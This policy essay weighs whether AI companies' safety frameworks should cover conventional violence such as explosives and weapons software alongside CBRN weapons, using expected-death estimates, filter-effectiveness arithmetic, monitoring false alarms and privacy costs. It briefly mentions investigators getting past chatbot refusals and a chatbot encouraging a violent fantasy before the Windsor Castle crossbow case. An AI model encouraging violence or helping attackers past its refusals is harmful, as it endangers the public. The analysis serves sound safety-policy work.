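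Many people think that one event with a million deaths is worse than a million separate deaths. In the worked example, the 1,200 deaths a year are an average from one additional epidemic about every 83 years, while the conventional deaths occur every year. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes an insurance model that estimates the frequency of AI disasters separately from the size of the losses. Insurers care about more than the average because a single very bad year can bankrupt them. A society might likewise pay extra to avoid a loss from which it could not recover.

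If people count each death in such an event as twice as bad, the break-even probability halves to 0.0068 percent. The objection is that someone who dies in a shooting loses as much as someone who dies in a pandemic. A catastrophe does cause further deaths, for instance when hospitals can't treat other patients, but those belong in the estimated toll. Using them to justify extra weight as well would count them twice.

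Future generations could matter more than anything in the table. Suppose one in a million of the additional epidemics caused human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would add about 100 expected deaths a year. If a hundred times as many people would otherwise live in the future, and their lives count equally, the expected loss would be about 10,000 lives a year. But nobody has evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, and a tiny probability of extinction can be used to justify almost any priority. Extinction risk also may not justify prioritizing biology, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI and nuclear weapons were more likely to cause extinction.

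The calculation also ignores how AI can help prevent harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that if AI-assisted defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common cybercrime, the total added harm would fall from about $68 billion to $31 billion. Police might also use AI to find plots, and scientists might use it to develop vaccines faster. No comparable estimate exists for violence, so it isn't clear whether including prevention would reduce the expected harm more for conventional violence or for CBRN weapons.

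### How much the uncertainty matters

Among Righetti's reviewers, the uncertainty grew with each step of the calculation. The range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths. In the 2022 tournament, the median biology expert gave a 10.25 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. That implies more than 100,000 expected deaths a year from all such pandemics, whether or not they involve AI. But a tenth of the superforecasters gave a probability that rounds to zero.

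The estimate for conventional violence is not much more certain, even though its baseline comes from real deaths. If AI assists between 1 and 50 percent of attacks and makes those attacks 1 to 50 percent deadlier, it could cause anywhere from fewer than one to 1,700 extra terrorism deaths a year.

Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, but expected harm depends on the mean, which a few very large simulated results pull upward. If the results are roughly lognormal, as products of several uncertain factors often are, the mean is about four times the median. AI would then add nearly 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. The same adjustment applies to conventional attacks, but their total can't grow as much unless AI-assisted attacks begin killing far more people than conventional attacks do now.

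According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons is in estimating risk from what AI can do, and it is unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are most common for CBRN because there are no reliable estimates of the risk itself.

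Better evidence on conventional violence would be cheaper to collect. If police routinely recorded whether attackers had used AI, and for what, researchers could replace the assumed 20 percent with a measured share.

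## What safeguards can prevent and how frameworks could change

Even with a reliable ranking of the risks, a company deciding where to assign its next employee would need to estimate how many deaths the extra work would prevent and what it would cost. A company that has worked on one danger for years has usually taken the easy steps already.

In the worked examples, AI adds 1,200 deaths a year from epidemics and 136 from conventional terrorism. If a new team could cut the first figure by 1 percent or the second by 10 percent, it would prevent 12 deaths a year by working on epidemics and about 14 by working on terrorism, even though the risk from epidemics is about nine times as large. Working on terrorism loses this advantage if the gap between the risks is wide enough. Righetti's median figures imply 12,000 added deaths a year from epidemics. One percent of that is 120, so the team would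 have to cut AI's contribution to terrorism by 88 percent to prevent as many deaths.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that sorting risks by severity lets companies allocate resources "proportionally to potential likelihood and impact". That rule does not account for what the resources would achieve. Even so, a company that applied it to the 1,200 and 136 deaths would assign about a tenth of its combined staff for the two dangers to conventional terrorism.

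Money is a weak reason to leave explosives out of a safety framework. Anthropic's job advertisement *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) offers $245,000 to $285,000 a year. Suppose the employee costs $1 million a year, including computing and support, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies assume when they assess safety rules. The job would then be worth its cost if it prevented one death every ten years. Attention is scarcer than money, because the engineers who build filters and the executives who approve releases can handle only so many problems at once. Every new filter also blocks some people who mean no harm.

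### Where blocking an answer prevents an attack

A filter prevents an attack only if the attacker would have used that company's model, the filter catches the request, and the attacker finds no adequate substitute. Suppose half of the attackers who use AI choose a model with filters, a new explosives filter catches 80 percent of their dangerous requests, and 20 percent of the people it blocks find no adequate substitute. The filter would then prevent 8 percent of AI's added harm (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 11 of the 136 deaths if they all involve bombs.

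For biology, suppose a filter already catches 80 percent of dangerous requests and more work would raise that to 85 percent. If half of the people it blocks find no substitute, the improvement removes 1.25 percent of the added harm (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5), or 15 of the 1,200 deaths. These percentages are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the share of blocked people who find no substitute. If only 5 percent of blocked bombers found none, the explosives filter would prevent fewer than three deaths a year.

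Weapons differ a good deal on these points, and the differences don't follow the line between CBRN and conventional weapons.

| | Contagious agents | Explosives | Guns, vehicles and knives | Weapons software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Fairly narrow | Broader | Attackers need very little | Broad, and shared with civilian engineering |
| Substitutes for a filtered chatbot | Scientific papers, downloadable models | Manuals, videos, downloadable models | Hardly needed | Human programmers, weaker downloadable models |
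| Legitimate users a block would hinder | Some biologists | Miners, chemists, students, novelists | Hunters, gun owners, drivers | Drone and robotics engineers |
| Does lack of information stop attackers? | Often, along with lack of laboratory skill | Sometimes | Rarely | Often, if they already have the hardware |

A biology filter can focus on a limited set of pathogens and techniques. A rule for weapons software is harder to write because the code that keeps a delivery drone steady in the wind also keeps an armed drone steady. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), another job advertisement, acknowledges that a clear boundary is hard to define when "the same capabilities that serve civilian engineering and research" can contribute to a weapon.

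Dangerous biology can also look like ordinary research. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, called for restricting the most capable tools to trusted researchers. This is practical in advanced biology because most people who need such help work for a university, hospital or company that can vouch for them. A similar scheme might work for explosives engineers, since many countries license people who use explosives at work. It would not work for guns, which tens of millions of Americans own without belonging to an institution that could vouch for them.

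People can get around any filter by using a substitute, but the substitute is not always as good. A filter that blocks troubleshooting prevents more harm than one that blocks recipes, because a search engine can't diagnose a particular bomber's mistake. For weapons software, the substitutes can be much less capable. In Anthropic's drone tests, the downloadable Kimi K3 hit the parked car less than a fifth as often as Claude Opus 5. Until downloadable models catch up, blocking weapons builders from using Opus 5 denies them valuable help.

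A filter might have achieved little against a patient attacker like Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist. In July 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo, then 69 more on the island of Utøya, nearly all by shooting them. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describe how he carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and use the case to challenge the idea that a lack of hands-on skill protects society from biological weapons.

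If written information was enough for a determined amateur to build a bomb, a chatbot that explained it more quickly could help less patient people build one. But Breivik built his without a chatbot, so filtering a chatbot's answers would at most have kept him from building it faster. It would not have prevented the shootings, which killed most of his victims.

### False alarms when dangerous users are rare

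When very few users are dangerous, even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If a detector flags 90 percent of the planners and one in a thousand other users, it flags 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous.

Human reviewers can greatly improve this. If they clear 99 percent of the innocent people and keep 90 percent of the planners, 81 planners and about 1,000 innocent people remain. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people, which a large company can easily afford.

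The more serious harm is to the 1,000 innocent people, and it depends on what the company does next. Losing a conversation is a nuisance, but a visit from armed police can do lasting damage. A company should demand much stronger evidence before calling the police than before ending a chat. Biology filters also produce many false alarms, but wrongly withholding an answer does much less harm than wrongly calling the police.

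### How companies handle conventional violence now

OpenAI described its approach to violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about history or prevention. Automated systems analyze what users write and how they behave, and trained staff review the conversations these systems flag. If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI bans the user, who can appeal. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

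OpenAI investigates a few cases in more depth and notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That resembles the standard it applied to the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, which it banned without telling the police. In its April statement, OpenAI adds that it may refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

On October 30, OpenAI announced further limits. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. These limits apply to every user, including criminologists, whatever their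 reason for asking. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

Under stricter rules for teenagers, OpenAI will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems even if a question appears harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The company uses age prediction to identify many of these users, and adults it misclassifies can verify their age.

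The limits on discussing past attacks make more sense as a way to avoid feeding an obsession or encouraging imitation than as a way to deny attackers information, because anyone can read about Columbine elsewhere. A user who spends months discussing earlier killers with a responsive chatbot may become more committed to violence without learning anything new. The limits could therefore reduce the number of attempts even if they did not make attackers less skilled. OpenAI has published no evidence of how large that reduction might be, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company did not define the warning signs that lead to more cautious answers.

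OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. It will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, with anonymized examples and supporting data. But Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figures, such as the number of bans, ended chats or referrals by country, or the error rate of its age prediction. The most useful figures would be how many accounts the automated systems flagged, how many of those the reviewers cleared, and how many referrals the police considered credible. If OpenAI published these, outsiders could replace the invented figures in the false-alarm example with real ones.

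Anthropic has been recruiting weapons specialists. For the job on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, it requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but suggests a good candidate may have a doctorate in a relevant field and at least five years' experience. The specialist will design tests, review users' traffic for violations, help build detection systems and respond to urgent cases. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at the company for people to prevent misuse, including analysts of chemicals and explosives.

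The conventional weapons job, which Anthropic first advertised on August 21, goes further. The new manager will be responsible for a policy on every class of conventional weapon, from firearms to autonomous systems that choose their own targets, and for building tests of how much Claude could contribute to weapons development. By then, Anthropic had found several groups using Claude for such work, including the missile developers in Yemen. The advertisement is good evidence that Anthropic considers conventional weapons worth testing for, but Anthropic does not commit in it to publishing the results or using them in release decisions.

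### What a framework entry would add

A framework entry for conventional violence could add to any rules, filters and specialists a company already has, because a usage policy does not state in advance how capable a model must become before the company has to do more. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so outsiders can see its judgment on that risk. The company has no threshold for explosives, so it has no equivalent finding to publish.

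Companies' tests of their usage rules measure how often a model behaves well. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports how the model responded to prompts related to the Usage Policy. Such tests do not measure how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals, as the Government Accountability Office's investigators did with all four chatbots they tested. To measure that, a company has to test the model with its safeguards turned off, as the Active Site trial did for laboratory work.

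A framework can also lead a company to disclose failures. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters had not run on contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse was serious, but the public learned of it because Anthropic reports on how it manages the dangers its framework covers. The company would be under less pressure to disclose a similar failure in a filter for explosives.

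Outside review of AI companies is growing, though mostly for purposes other than checking how they handle conventional violence. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. These groups could check how well OpenAI detects planned violence if the agreed scope includes it. The most prominent outside tests so far of how chatbots handle bombings and shootings came from the Government Accountability Office and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had no access to the companies' internal records.

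Still, a vague framework entry for explosives could leave a company free to do what it does now. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

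Most of the twelve companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so their frameworks are unlikely to require anyone to search for evidence that an unlisted danger should be added.

An entry in a company's framework might have legal force in California. Stelling and colleagues write that companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine would make a promise to test for explosives more credible, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to make one. OpenAI may be able to avoid this problem because it maintains two documents. It says that its *Preparedness Framework* can cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", so it could add explosives there and leave its compliance document unchanged.

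### The privacy cost of monitoring and reporting

Monitoring for violence means human reviewers sometimes read private conversations. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and requires them to keep what they read confidential. Even so, some people who tell chatbots about rage, abuse or violent thoughts that frighten them may stop asking for help if they fear a visit from the police. Others may switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company monitors their conversations.

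A referral to the authorities can lead to weeks in custody for the user. Rijo cites a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police arrested on suspicion of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and orders to stay away from his son.

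The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what the farmer wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter because a chatbot can encourage a violent fantasy, as one did before Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow. If the farmer meant to kill his son, the referral may have saved the boy's life. Otherwise, an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom over a conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI cited the case as an example of its referrals doing good, but the public evidence does not yet establish whether the farmer meant to kill his son.

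Capability tests avoid this problem because they examine the model and don't require reading anyone's conversations. They can't catch a particular attacker, so they don't replace monitoring. But if tests showed that a model added almost nothing to what bombers can find elsewhere, the company would have less reason to scrutinize everyone who asks about explosives and could concentrate on users who express an intent to hurt someone.

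### A separate threshold for explosives

A company could adapt Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons to conventional explosives. A model would cross the new threshold if it significantly helped someone with basic technical training to build a bomb that could kill more than 50 people. The company should define "significantly" with a number. For example, it could mean that the share of novices who produce a design experts judge workable is twice as high with the model as with only a search engine.

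The main objection to adding explosives to the frameworks is that it would dilute attention. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for a narrow set of risks, which it selects by criteria much like OpenAI's. For comparison, the forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Almost no truck bombing would meet that definition. If companies add explosives, campaigners could then demand thresholds for arson, poisoning and stalking, and with so many thresholds, executives might stop treating a crossed one as urgent.

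This is a good argument against treating bombs like pandemics. It is weaker against a second tier with lighter requirements, such as filters and monitoring but no automatic delay to a release. The companies don't need the same safeguards for every danger. Expensive protection against theft makes sense for a model that could help start a pandemic, but it makes much less sense if the model's only dangerous skill is one a thief could get from a downloadable model. A strict threshold of 1,000 deaths would also exclude most chemical attacks, even though the frameworks cover them.

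A threshold for explosives would still leave out guns, which accounted for most terrorism deaths in the Western countries that Tessler and colleagues studied. A useful threshold for guns would be hard to write, because novices can already use guns and a model would add little to their skill. Weapons software is a better candidate for a second threshold, since AI has already helped people build it and Anthropic has a way to measure that ability.

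### Published tests for explosives

Companies could publish results from tests on conventional violence before anyone agrees on a threshold. A controlled trial with novices, like those for CBRN weapons, would show how much a model helps them when its safeguards are off. It should cost far less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial, because nobody would need to spend eight weeks in a lab.

Publishing test results could help attackers. A ranking of models by their skill with explosives would show a bomber which one to use, and detailed questions could reveal which problems matter most. In biology, companies already reduce this risk by publishing scores and withholding the sensitive questions. Comparing a model only with a search engine would also reveal less than ranking competing products.

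The tests could also make models more dangerous. The Jerusalem Post reported a warning that hardening models against weapons questions may expose them to more weapons data, even if their developers instruct them not to use it. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping test material out of later training. The concern applies at least as strongly to biology, where companies have decided that the test results are worth having.

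It makes sense to publish tests before deciding on a threshold, because either result would be useful. If the tests found almost no uplift, companies could leave explosives out of their frameworks for a stated reason that outsiders could check. Large uplift would give much better evidence for a threshold than there is now.

### Separate entries for each type of CBRN weapon

OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons. If frameworks had a separate entry for each weapon, companies would need evidence on each one. In Amazon's trial, the model materially improved radiological plans but not biological ones, so a company that relied on the biological result would have missed the only uplift the trial confirmed.

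Hersman and Nelson want distinct tests for this reason, but they also identify the main difficulty, which is that companies "lack the classified intelligence" to understand some of these threats. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A test that a company designs from public sources might give high scores to answers that impress a chemist but are useless to a weapons builder, or it might miss a dangerous shortcut. Governments could write the questions and return only a score, though the public would then have to trust a result it couldn't examine.

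Four entries would also take more work than one, and some of that work would go to weapons with little recorded harm, such as dirty bombs. But a company need not put equal effort into each. Once it has estimated the risks separately, it can justify testing for contagious agents with every major release and for dirty bombs less often. A single label makes it harder to see that the four deserve different amounts of attention.

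### A limit on total harm over a year

A limit on total harm over a year would count small attacks together. Twenty-five attacks that each killed two people would reach a limit of 50 deaths, though none would come near it alone. The laws in California and New York and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set their thresholds at more than 50 deaths, so a limit copied from them would require 51. This change suits conventional violence better than the other changes do, because most deaths from conventional violence occur in attacks far too small to count as catastrophes.

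The main objection is that nobody can say how many deaths a model caused. Suppose all 25 attackers had used the same chatbot, and investigators concluded that without it, each attack would have had a one-in-ten chance of not happening. The model's expected contribution would be five of the 50 deaths. Investigators could rarely establish even that one-in-ten figure.

Simply counting killers who used a chatbot would be worse. If a chatbot had a billion users who committed homicide at the world's average annual rate of 5.1 per 100,000, they would kill about 51,000 people a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Popular products would exceed the limit every year, while a dangerous product with few users might never reach it.

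A limit for each company would also miss harm that is spread across the industry. If ten companies each contributed to 40 different deaths, none would exceed the limit of 50, but the total would be 400. Only a government or an independent body could add up the deaths across companies. A strict limit would also give companies a reason not to investigate, since the most thorough company would find the most deaths that count against it.

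A yearly total would work better as a reason to investigate than as a rule for withdrawing a model. Companies could report every known attack in which their product gave the attacker substantial practical help, along with the weapon, the number of victims and the kind of help. If the total rose above an agreed number, outside experts would examine the cases and decide whether the company needed better filters or a new capability threshold. They would not have to attribute each death to a model, but they would need access to chat logs, which raises the privacy problem again.
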